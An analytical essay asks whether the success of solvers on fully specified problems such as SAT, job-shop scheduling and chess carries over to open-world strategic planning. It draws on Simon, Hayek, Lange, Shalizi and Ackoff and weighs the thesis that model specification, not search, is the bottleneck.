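# From Solved Problems to Strategy: Does Success at Well-Specified Optimization Carry Over to Open-World Planning?

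## What a solver is given and what a strategist lacks

Automated planning and optimisation are branches of computer science in which a person describes a problem in a formal language and a program searches possible courses of action for one that reaches the goal or scores well enough. Such programs schedule factories, check chip designs and play chess better than any human. Strategy, as companies, armies and governments practise it, also means choosing actions to reach a goal. But a factory scheduling program is given a complete description of the problem before it starts, while a strategist has to put one together from partial information as the situation develops, among other people who are doing the same.

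AI researchers deliberately turned to fully specified problems. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, recounts that the AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated. After an impasse in the 1980s, researchers moved from writing programs for ill-defined problems to designing algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. Most of the famous successes since then have come from the second approach.

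### The parts of a model

A model is a description of a situation that a program can use to work out what its actions will lead to. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* sets the bar low: anything that lets an agent predict how its environment will respond counts, so a simulator that produces one plausible outcome at a time is a model just as much as a full table of probabilities. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, give a definition general enough to cover everything from a logic puzzle to poker. Its main parts are:

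- a set of players, *N*
- a set of world states, *W*, one of which is the starting state
- the actions, *A*, open to each player in each state
- a transition function, *T*(*w*, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state when the players take the joint action *a* in state *w*
- an observation function, *O*, which fixes what each player sees after a move, privately and in common with the others
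- a reward function, *R*, which gives each player's gain or loss.

In each round, the players choose actions, the world moves to a new state, and everyone receives an observation. This repeats until a final state is reached. Each player tries to collect as much total reward as possible, but may not see a reward when it comes. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet and does not look inside straight away.

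A small scheduling problem shows how little it can take to fill in these parts. Suppose a workshop has a lathe, a press, and three orders to finish. Each order needs both machines in a fixed sequence, each machine handles one order at a time, and an operation can't be interrupted once it starts.

| Order | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | lathe, 3 hours | press, 2 hours |
| B | press, 2 hours | lathe, 4 hours |
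| C | lathe, 2 hours | press, 3 hours |

The goal is to finish the last order as early as possible, and the problem needs no further specification. Computer scientists call it a job shop. *The Job Shop Problem*, a tutorial for Google's optimisation software, turns a table like this into variables for the start times and constraints that keep the tasks in order and stop them overlapping. The data for its example, three jobs on three machines, fit on three lines of code.

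The scheduling problem specifies every part of the model. The scheduler is the only player. The state consists of the hour, the finished operations and whatever is running on each machine. The actions are to start an available operation or to wait. Transitions are deterministic because each operation takes exactly the hours listed in the table. The scheduler sees the full state, and the reward is higher the sooner the last order is done.

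Search is computation that compares courses of action inside a model. A schedule here is the sequence in which each machine takes the three orders. The lathe and the press each have six possible sequences, which makes 36 combinations. Fourteen of them deadlock. For example, if the lathe must take B before A while the press must take A before B, each machine waits forever for the other. Among the remaining 22, running A, B, C on the lathe and B, A, C on the press takes 12 hours. Running C, A, B on the lathe and B, C, A on the press takes 9, and no schedule can beat that, because the lathe alone has nine hours of work. Ten jobs on ten machines have about 4 × 10^65 combinations, so a program needs a better method than listing them all.

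A solver is a program that does this for any problem of a given type. A SAT solver, for instance, takes a logical formula and determines whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. Geffner points out that solvers need no training; they compute the answer from the model alone. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel, makes explicit that the user writes the model and the solver takes it as input.

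The output may be a fixed plan, like the nine-hour schedule. Where chance or other players can upset a fixed plan, the planner needs a policy, a rule for picking the next action. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes a player's policy as π(*a* | *h*), the probability of taking action *a* given *h*, the history of everything that player has seen and done.

### The same parts for a firm going abroad

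A firm that makes kitchen appliances in one country may be deciding whether to sell them in another. Its managers can try to fill in the same entries.

The players include the firm, the established local makers and probably the big retailers. The managers can't look up whether one of those retailers will launch a cheap appliance under its own name and so become a rival. States are even harder to specify, because a state should hold every fact that bears on what happens next, and the firm has no list of those facts. The exchange rate and the tariff obviously belong on it, and so perhaps does the reputation of the last foreign brand that tried and left. The firm can list some actions more easily, such as exporting, licensing its designs, forming a joint venture or buying a local maker, but a distributor may propose an arrangement that nobody at the firm had thought of, adding to the set of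 actions in the middle of the decision.

The biggest gap is in the transitions, the rules for what follows from each action. In the workshop, order A spends two hours on the press. The firm would need a rule something like "if we price ten per cent below the market leader, the leader will match the cut within six months with probability 0.3." An analyst can write down 0.3, but there are few comparable cases to check it against, and the leader's managers may not yet know what they would do.

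The firm has only some of the observations it needs. It will see its own sales and can buy surveys, but it can't see its rivals' costs and plans, and it must estimate how well survey answers predict purchases. The directors also disagree about the reward, since some want profit within five years and others want market share. A new chief executive may change which goal takes priority after the factory is built.

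The firm still knows its own costs, cash and contracts, and it knows the published tariff. Its analysts can build a spreadsheet with four ways of entering and five scenarios, and a solver would immediately find the best option in it. The spreadsheet is a good model in the formal sense, but it may be wrong about the country. A faster solver working on the same spreadsheet would not reduce that model error (the difference between the planner's model and the world).

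The firm could also try to act without a model. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) contrasts the solver, which can plan ahead but needs knowledge of its environment, with a "controller", which can act without that knowledge but cannot plan and must explore. Exploring a maze wastes a few steps, but the firm would have to explore by launching real products.

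### Five conditions that are easy to run together

The workshop is easier than the foreign market for several separate reasons, and textbooks tend to introduce planning with all of these simplifications at once. The chapter on basic planning in *Artificial Intelligence*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, assumes a single agent, predictable actions, no outside events, a fully visible state and a goal stated in advance. Simplifying is a sensible way to make progress, and *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*, also by Poole and Mackworth, describes the whole field as having advanced through such assumptions. But making them all together makes it hard to tell which one a given success depended on. Five conditions matter most for strategy.

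The rules are known if the planner has the outcome of every action, or at least the probabilities of the outcomes. The state is visible if the planner can see the current situation. A planner can easily have one without the other. *Task Environments*, a set of reader's notes by Alex, relays two examples from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. A solitaire player knows all the rules but cannot see the face-down cards. Someone starting a new video game may see the whole map without knowing what the buttons do.

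In an environment that does not react, nobody changes their behaviour in response to the planner, though other people may be present. *Agent Design Space*, from the later edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, accepts treating other agents as part of nature if they will not change what they do in response to the planner's action. A corner shop can treat the national price of milk that way, but a supermarket chain cannot, because others react to what it does.

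When trials are free and repeatable, the planner can test an action, undo it and test another. The scheduler does this thousands of times inside the computer. In medicine, trials cost money. *Agent Design Space* notes that drug companies spend billions of dollars on randomised trials because merely observing patients does not reveal what a treatment does.

A fixed goal is one that doesn't change and that the planner knows. Russell and Norvig's counterexample is a personal assistant that has to learn its owner's preferences as it works.

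The table compares seven activities on the five conditions. Diplomacy is a board game of conquest for seven players, who negotiate in private and then move simultaneously.

| | Known rules | Visible state | Environment does not react | Free, repeatable trials | Fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scheduling, as written down | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
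| Chess | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Poker | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Diplomacy | for the board, not for the talks | board yes, private talks no | no | against programs yes, against people few | yes |
| Running a company | in part | in part | no | few, and costly | disputed, and open to change |
| War | in small part | in small part | no | exercises only | often shifts |

Chess differs from SAT in one column of the table, and poker differs in two, but poker's rules still specify exactly what is hidden and from whom. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) uses a model in which a player's private observations contain that player's own cards, and the public observations contain the shared cards and everybody's bets. A program that beats professionals at poker is therefore good evidence that machines can cope with hidden cards and bluffing opponents, but much weaker evidence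 that they can cope with a game in which nobody knows what is in the deck.

Two of the columns also tend to go together, because anyone who has the full rules can simulate the game and needs only computing time to run trials. A company that lacks the rules of its market usually has to pay for its trials.

The last two rows are rough judgements, and the cases within each vary a lot. Some of what people call strategy is already fairly well specified. A restaurant chain opening its four-hundredth branch has good estimates of what will happen, plenty of earlier trials and a settled goal, so it is closer to the scheduling row than to a start-up with a new kind of product.

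### Simon on where structure comes from

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, asked whether the methods that work on problems like the workshop's can also solve problems like the firm's. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. There is a definite test for a solution, which a machine can apply. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between. It can also represent the moves, including those it might consider and reject, and any knowledge it could acquire about the problem. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation captures the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation. A problem is ill-structured if it lacks at least one of these characteristics.

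Simon then argues that hardly any problem is well structured. He excludes even chess, because the best move exists in principle but no program can compute it. The program instead maximises an approximate score and has to revise its evaluation when the opponent does something unexpected. He calls chess well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. In his view, the world presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. Somebody prepared the workshop problem in this way by timing the press, deciding to ignore breakdowns, and choosing the finishing hour as the objective over, say, the best customer's patience. Simon grants that "much problem solving effort is directed at structuring problems" and only a fraction at solving them afterwards.

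Simon nevertheless concluded that an ordinary problem solver should be enough, without any new kind of mechanism, if it is coupled to a large memory that keeps revising the problem. An architect designing a house begins with almost no constraints and no list of possible designs. But the task brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind a roof and a heating system, and each of these is a small, fairly well-structured problem by the time the architect gets to it. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. About fourteen departments had a say in the final details, and each had a fairly clear task, though the process as a whole met none of the six criteria. He argued that a robot can work the same way by correcting its picture of the room whenever it encounters something unexpected. Reed (2016), in *The Structure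 of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, revisited the argument after four decades of research and largely agreed with Simon, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

The argument is strongest where the missing structure already exists somewhere. The architect can get the information from memory, handbooks or specialists, and the difficulty is retrieving it at the right moment. Chess is similar because the rules supply all the information and only computing power is lacking; programs have since far surpassed human players under the same rules. The appliance firm, however, can't look up how the market leader will respond. Simon's robot is closer to the firm's situation because it also learns from the world, but it discovers a mistake one step later and can usually step back, while the firm may discover one only after it has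 built the factory.

Simon's essay thus supports both sides of an unresolved dispute. Those who hold the specification thesis, the view that obtaining a correct model is the main limit on strategic planning, can cite his point that much of the effort goes into structuring the problem. Their opponents can cite his expectation that the same methods would work on well-structured and ill-structured problems, a distinction he considered blurred. Programs now search complete models far better than people do. The dispute is over whether that ability carries over to planning in which someone must first find out the rules, much of the information is hidden and other people adapt, or is limited to what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where the planner can list every relevant possibility beforehand.

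## The argument that the model, not the search, is the bottleneck

Defenders of the specification thesis expect little of that ability to carry over. Their argument has five premises:

1. Solvers succeed because they hold a complete, correct model that they can query cheaply.
2. A strategist in the world starts without such a model.
3. Computation alone cannot supply one, because the planner also needs observations, and these are slow and costly.
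4. More search over a wrong model helps little, or does harm.
5. Other agents change their behaviour, so a model expires after the planner has obtained it.

They conclude that the model is the bottleneck in strategic planning, and search is not.

To query a model is to try an action inside it and read off the result, which costs the workshop scheduler almost nothing.

The argument needs several premises at once. If computation alone could supply a model, the firm would only need a larger computer. If plans based on a rough model usually did about as well as plans based on an accurate one, the firm could use the rough one. If models never expired, a planner could build a good one once, and after that only better search would help. The premise about why solvers succeed is more defensive, explaining why beating every human at chess is not much evidence that a program could run a company.

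All five premises are matters of degree. An inattentive rival, for instance, may take years to respond to a price cut. So the thesis could be true of the appliance firm and false of the restaurant chain. Economists call a version of the last premise the Lucas critique. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have used similar reasoning to argue that AI systems would have only a limited advantage in long-range strategy.

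### What "bottleneck" means

A planner's results depend on the quality of its model, *m*, and on how much it searches, *s*. Write *V*(*m*, *s*) for the average result in the world. The model is the bottleneck if, from where the planner now stands, a step up in model quality raises *V* by more than a step up in search does:

*V*(*m* + Δ*m*, *s*) − *V*(*m*, *s*) > *V*(*m*, *s* + Δ*s*) − *V*(*m*, *s*)

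The comparison is only fair if the two steps cost about the same.

Imagine a manufacturer about to enter forty similar towns. It assigns ten towns at random to each of four groups. In one group it plans as usual. In another it spends an extra million on computing, so that the solver examines far more plans. In a third it spends the million on trial sales and interviews with retailers, which improve the model, and in the last it does both. Five years later it compares the average profit per town. The payoffs here are invented, in thousands:

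| | Usual search | More search |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual model** | 100 | 110 |
| **Better model** | 160 | 210 |

Starting from the top left, more search adds 10 and a better model adds 60, so the model is the bottleneck. But once the better model is in place, more search adds 50. A planner with a poor model may gain almost nothing from more search and wrongly conclude that search is worthless. If the top-right figure were 170, search would be the bottleneck. If it were 80, more search would do harm, which is the stronger version of premise 4.

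The manufacturer has to judge search by the profit it actually earned, because the profit its model predicts would make search look good in every case. Searching longer never lowers the predicted score of a solver that keeps the best plan found so far, whether or not the model is right.

A program that finds a new pattern in the manufacturer's old sales records is improving the model, so the specification thesis is compatible with large gains from computing. A critic can fairly reply that the thesis then puts no limit on what a very powerful computer could achieve unless observations are scarce, and the argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3. But no amount of computing will recover the market leader's reaction to a foreign entrant from records of a period when no foreign firm entered.

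### Lange, Hayek and the equations of an economy

Economists argued about much of this in the socialist calculation debate, which Ludwig von Mises began. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts his claim that nobody could compare production plans rationally without market prices for machines and materials, and that common ownership would abolish those prices. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown, however, that a system of simultaneous equations could describe a socialist economy in equilibrium, with the prices as its solution. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that the search for that solution would fail in practice, because nobody could solve thousands of equations.

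The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Hayek and Robbins with a procedure in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). The planners start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat. The new price is *p* + *k*(*D* − *S*), where *p* is the old price, *D* is demand at that price, *S* is supply and *k* is a positive number. Three decades later, Lange admitted that he had simply assumed prices would settle at an equilibrium. But by then he had a simpler answer, which was that an electronic computer could solve the equations in under a second. He described the market as a computing device from before electronics.

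By 1945, Hayek had changed his objection. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) granted that a planner with all the relevant information, settled preferences and complete knowledge of the available means would face a problem "purely of logic", but denied that anyone is ever in that position. The facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people. One person knows of a half-idle machine, and a shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail empty. To send such facts to a central office, people have to turn them into statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. The facts also keep changing, and Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because of change.

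Hayek's alternative to central planning was to let many people plan separately and coordinate through prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world economise without knowing why and with hardly any model of the tin industry. His argument therefore gives the specification thesis only limited support. He was writing about a central authority that would replace the market, but a company, or an AI working for one, can stay in the market and read the prices. It still needs to know what its rivals will do, but it avoids much of the central planner's problem.

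Lange's trial-and-error procedure is a better reply to Hayek than his computer is. Planners who adjust prices don't need to know the equations; they only have to notice which goods run out and which pile up. This partly answers the objection, but the planners must wait for each shortage to appear, and they will miss differences among goods that share a price. The computer works faster but needs someone to supply the equations first, so in speeding up the search, Lange gave up the part of his scheme that gathered information.

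Lange also saw that the data change over time. Investment changes incomes, techniques and wants. His example was a television industry, which creates the demand for television sets. He counted this against markets, whose prices reflect present conditions, and wanted planners to compute future prices instead. But computing those prices requires a forecast of what people will want, which again depends on having the right model.

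The best modern reply to Hayek is that technology may be changing how much knowledge has to stay local. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the situation even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, develop this idea in a model of who should make decisions. AI can codify what a local manager knows but has never written down, and it lets headquarters process far more information. Both effects favour moving decisions to the centre. Their framework predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this.

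That seriously challenges premise 3 where somebody already has the knowledge. If a firm's salespeople know which retailers are unhappy with the market leader, an AI that reads all their notes could give headquarters a much better model without any new trials. Such an AI would help less with facts that nobody has yet. Larger firms are only indirect evidence about knowledge, since firms grow for many reasons.

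Supporters of planning tend to rely on stable demand. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) treats computation as settled and proposes using machine learning to forecast demand where consumption patterns change slowly. That is reasonable for rice and electricity, but much less so for a new product. Direct tests have not yet addressed discovery, which is the difficult part. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares several institutions for allocating resources, but acknowledges that its experiment does not yet give them all the same discovery problem.

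### Shalizi's planner with perfect data

The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines what would happen if planners did have the data. It considers the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich's dream of planning with linear programming, which he pioneered. In a linear programming problem of this kind, the planner chooses a list of outputs, *y*, to maximise their total value, *v* · *y*, subject to *Cy* ≤ *x*, where *x* lists the available resources and the table *C* gives the amount of each resource needed to make one unit of each product.

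For *n* variables, *m* constraints and an allowed error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi knew of put the number of arithmetic steps in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If the constraints grow along with the variables, the work grows roughly as *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. A coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, the number of variables rises to 12 billion and the computing time to about a thousand years. Accepting a less exact answer barely helps, because the computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Setting prices and leaving the rest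 to the factories doesn't help much either, since as far as anyone knew, computing the best prices was as hard as computing the best plan.

All this assumes that costs rise in proportion to output. Real production often has fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs a minimum amount however few passengers it carries. These methods cannot solve problems with fixed costs, and no general-purpose method solves them efficiently.

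Then somebody has to choose *v*, the relative value of every product in every place. A planner would have to invent most of these numbers, and citizens disagree about them. If citizens vote on a summary of the plan, officials still have to fill in the details, which are just as much a matter of values.

Shalizi's essay therefore suggests that missing information is not the only reason central planning fails. Planners who had all the facts about resources and factories would still be stuck. His argument about computation is also evidence against the specification thesis, because it describes a case in which search would be the bottleneck even with a complete model. His argument about choosing values fits the thesis better, because a model includes a definition of success, and nobody can write one down here.

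Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who favours planning, had argued that the calculation is easy because each product uses only a few inputs. A follow-up post, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012), replies that Cockshott had solved the different problem of adding up the resources a plan needs once somebody has decided what to make and how to make it. Shalizi seems right about this, but a better reply to him is that few strategists need to plan a whole economy down to individual products. He himself accepted that this kind of planning works with good data, an unambiguous goal and a limited scope, and that "the difficulties are about scale, not principle". A firm has a much smaller problem and can take profit as its goal, but it still may not have good data. On Shalizi's own account, then, missing information matters more, relative to computing, for a firm than it would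 for a Soviet planner with perfect records.

### Ackoff and the managers' messes

Operational research, the use of scientific methods to help organisations make decisions, has applied solvers to management since the Second World War. Russell Ackoff helped to found it in the United States and later turned against it. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), he attacked its reliance on optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. In passages reproduced in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), he complained that the techniques now determined the problems, the reverse of how the field had once worked.

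Russell Ackoff argued that managers face "messes", systems of changing problems that affect one another. An analyst who solves one of these problems perfectly in isolation may make the others worse. Ackoff advised that a partial solution to the whole system is better than complete solutions to the parts taken separately (quoted in the collection WIST, 2015).

Ackoff (1986), in *Where do You Intend to Go Now?*, supported the charge with a history of the field. After the war, companies could sell whatever they made, so their main concern was production. Operational researchers did well at scheduling, queues and stock control, where human choice hardly mattered. By the 1960s companies had more capacity than demand and were competing for customers, and later they looked for growth through acquisitions and new products. Nobody could write those situations as a set of equations. In the early 1960s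 almost every major American and European corporation had an operational research group, but by the late 1970s, Ackoff wrote, companies had closed or demoted almost all of them.

This evidence is interesting because it comes from executives who were spending their own companies' money, and they seem to have valued solvers less as their problems became more strategic. But Ackoff also mentioned that business graduates and engineers had taken up the same techniques. A company might well close a specialist department once other employees can do its work, so the closures don't show that the techniques had failed.

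*Russ Ackoff's Parable* (2010), a column from the American professional society INFORMS, tells a story that illustrates what Ackoff thought the field was losing. A young analyst went to New York to find out why the lifts in a building took so long to arrive. He recommended mirrors in the lobby, and complaints fell sharply although the lifts ran as before. The story may be folklore, but it shows how changing the model can produce a gain that no search of lift schedules could have found, because mirrors were not among the possible actions.

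Ackoff's critics reasonably replied that the field had always included formulating problems. Reisman and Oral (2005), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, accept that abstract theory had come to dominate the journals, but they point to practitioners who kept revising the problem as they learned more about it. They quote the advice to analysts in a 1957 textbook, which Ackoff co-wrote, to identify everyone a decision affects and find out what those people want. Tomlinson (1981), in *Some dangerous misconceptions*, adds that the field had some of its most spectacular successes between 1937 and 1945, before it had any techniques.

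This defence of the profession works, but it also gives considerable support to the specification thesis, since the wartime researchers achieved so much with hardly any search. However, it also suggests that a skilled outsider can sometimes build a useful model of an unfamiliar situation quickly, even in a war, which makes premises 2 and 3 look less daunting.

Ackoff's own textbook also contains a challenge to premise 4. In *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, Ackoff and Sasieni warn that a solution improves a system only to the extent that the model describes the system accurately, but they also expect the solution to be considerably better than the procedure it replaces. When current practice is poor enough, a search over a rough model can still be worthwhile.

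## What the solvers' successes depend on

Ackoff and Sasieni's warning does not specify how accurate a model has to be. According to premise 1 of the specification thesis, solvers succeed because their models are complete, correct and take very little compute to query. If so, each successful method should contain a step that fails when the model is wrong.

### Clause learning

The formula that a SAT solver works on is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause requires at least one of several conditions to be true. Take a formula with two clauses:

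(not *x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*)

Suppose the solver tries making *x* true. The first clause then forces *y* to be true and the second forces it to be false. An older solver would back up and try something else. A modern one also identifies the choice that caused the conflict and adds a new clause, "not *x*", to the formula. Even in a formula with a hundred variables, that clause would rule out half of all possible assignments.

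*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) traces this method, conflict-driven clause learning, to GRASP and Chaff, two solvers from around 2000. It also describes a race between modern solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern computers, which showed that better algorithms had contributed more than better hardware.

The learned clause is safe because it follows from the other two. It stays safe if the user adds clauses, as *Tarmo* (2009) explains, but may become unsafe if the user removes any. Suppose the user deletes the second clause because it was a mistake, then adds a new requirement, *x*. Making both variables true now satisfies the formula, but a solver that has kept "not *x*" will find a contradiction and report that no solution exists. *Incremental QBF Solving* (2014) warns of the same error in formulas that can also require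 something to hold for every value of a variable.

Engineers get round this by adding a switch, *a*, to any clause they may want to withdraw, making it (not *x* or not *y* or *a*), and telling the solver to assume *a* is false. The solver then learns (not *x* or *a*), and making *a* true later disables both clauses. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm*, note that solvers slow down as these switches accumulate. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which clauses are doubtful, but the assumption that ruins a plan is often one nobody thought to question.

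### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound divides the possible plans into families and calculates, for each family, a result that no plan in it can beat. Suppose the solver has already found the workshop's nine-hour schedule. It can group the rest by which order goes last on the lathe, which has nine hours of work in any sequence. If C goes last, it then needs three hours on the press, so every such schedule takes at least 12 hours. If A goes last, it then needs two, so the minimum is 11. The solver can discard both families, which contain 24 of the 36 combinations, without working out any of their schedules.

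These minimums come from a relaxed problem, an easier version that leaves out some constraints, in this case the queue for the press. Dropping constraints cannot make the best finishing time later, so the relaxed problem's best time is a lower bound on the original problem's. *Fragment-Free Constraint Programming for the Preemptive Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (2026) tightens its relaxed problem in rounds, and the bound is valid even if time runs out partway through.

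The bound is only safe if the table is right. Suppose B has to cool for five hours after the lathe, and whoever wrote the table left this out, in effect entering a cooling time of zero. The "nine-hour" schedule then takes 14 hours, because B comes off the lathe last. With cooling included, the best schedule runs C, B, A on the lathe and takes 11 hours, but it belongs to a family that the solver has discarded. Running the solver for longer won't recover it, because the solver has already proved from the table that nothing beats nine hours.

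With a correct table, solvers can find optimal or near-optimal schedules. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave an AI coding agent a scheduling problem with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. The longest job takes 522,298 time units, so no schedule can be shorter. The best previously known schedule, from a commercial solver, took 533,080. A solver that the agent wrote found one that took 525,515, within 0.62% of this lower bound. On four of the ten problems in the same family, agent-written solvers found schedules that matched the lower bound for the problem, which proves them optimal.

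The agent made its breakthrough when it switched from trying to shorten complete schedules to fixing a deadline and shifting operations until no two needed the same machine at once. This was a much better way to search for a solution to the same problem. The researchers had supplied the rules and processing times, and a program could easily check any candidate schedule against them.

### Self-play

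AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The program starts with an untrained neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each training move, the program explores 800 simulated lines of play, guided by the network, and favours the moves it explored most. When the game ends, the rules determine the score, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the real scores and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, which improves later searches and so gives the network better examples to learn from.

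AlphaZero used an exact model of the game at every simulated move. It had "perfect knowledge of the game rules", which it used to work out each new position, recognise the end of a game and score it. It could therefore generate as many practice games as its computers could handle. It trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess games took nine hours, or roughly 1,400 games a second.

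AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Much of its strength came from how well its network could evaluate positions. The network had learned this from practice games that were correct by definition, because they followed the rules of chess. If one rule had been slightly wrong, say by letting pawns move backwards, the same training would have produced a superb player of a different game. The appliance firm could likewise use its spreadsheet to simulate 44 million market entries, but a program trained on them would learn to succeed in the spreadsheet's version of the market, even if that version was inaccurate.

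Premise 1 therefore describes these three methods well, although later programs have learned a model of the game for themselves.

### Whether hardness is the real obstacle

A solver can have a complete model of a problem and still fail to solve it. *Reinforcement Learning for Search Tree Size Minimization in Constraint Programming* (2025) improved the lower bounds for more than two dozen unsolved job-shop problems but solved only a few of them. Some of the remaining problems have just 20 jobs and 15 machines. Strategy may therefore be difficult because the search is too hard, however good the model is.

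A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists, so they expect the time needed to solve the worst cases of an NP-hard problem to become impractically long as the problem grows. SAT and job-shop scheduling are NP-hard.

In two guest posts for the author Charlie Stross, the novelist Ramez Naam argued that this kind of difficulty would limit AI. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised the posts but disputed them, and Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes them at length. Naam was arguing against the idea that an AI could redesign itself into something godlike almost overnight. He pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and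 still find molecules hard to simulate, because the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level.

The same reasoning applies to strategy. If each additional step in a plan multiplies the possibilities by ten, a computer that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead.

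Gwern replies that Naam's design example makes little sense, since an AI could produce an equally capable one just by copying itself. Gwern's more general reply is that hardness results apply to methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst. Real cases are often much easier. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, programs have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. Approximations also suffice for most purposes. By 2007 a program had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better with barcodes on the floor. Gwern adds that small advantages can compound.

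A company needs only a better strategy than its rivals have, not the best possible one, and those rivals face the same hard problems with slower methods. NP-hardness therefore doesn't rule out superhuman planning, but it still matters in particular cases, as it did for Shalizi's Soviet planners. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) observe in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that solvers routinely handle real formulas with millions of variables, yet nobody has a rigorous account of which real formulas are easy. A planner may therefore not know in advance whether its solver will finish.

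### Where the problem statement comes from

Gwern's examples of solved problems all start from a complete problem statement. The 0.0474% figure, for instance, measures a tour against a supplied list of cities and distances. It doesn't show how well a program would do if some roads were missing from the map. The reply therefore removes one obstacle to a superhuman strategist but barely weakens the specification thesis.

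Changing the problem is the partial exception, because a planner that can change its surroundings has less to learn about them. The appliance firm could sign a five-year contract with a retailer and no longer have to predict what that retailer will order, but it can't bind its rivals this way.

AI can also help write the problem statement. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, tested language models on 2,634 problems described in ordinary language. Each model had to identify the decisions, constraints and objective, then write a program to solve the problem. The best model averaged about 73% across nine benchmarks when it could run and revise its program. All the models were small, so the strongest current ones would probably do considerably better. But the descriptions already contained the facts and numbers, so the test measured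 how well the models translated descriptions into programs.

In practice, people often leave something they know out of the problem description because they never think to mention it. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that makes motors and assembles machines, each of which needs one motor. If nobody enters that requirement, the solver's best plan is to assemble three machines and make no motors. A manager changes the plan to two of each. Many different constraints would make two of each the best plan, so the correction doesn't identify which one was missing. A language model can guess the right one because it has some knowledge of what motors are for.

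Bouscary and colleagues built a system that combines such guesses with checks by a solver. It repaired 30 of 38 faulty models, while the best alternative repaired 23. This is good evidence that AI can reduce the work of specification when somebody recognises a bad plan on sight, but the appliance firm's managers may not recognise one until their products are in foreign shops.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

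The three methods depend to different degrees on the five conditions set out earlier: known rules, a visible state, an environment that does not react, freely repeatable trials and a fixed goal.

A program cannot discover by searching that the directors have changed the goal. If somebody tells it, the damage is limited. The scheduler recalculates its bounds and reconsiders the families of schedules it discarded, and the SAT solver drops the clauses it derived from the old requirement. AlphaZero loses more, because its network has learned which positions win under the old scoring and would have to train again.

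Self-play fails if each trial takes too long. At an hour per game, AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would have taken about 5,000 years to play one at a time. Slow trials hardly affect clause learning and branch-and-bound, because these methods work from the written formula or table and don't learn by practice.

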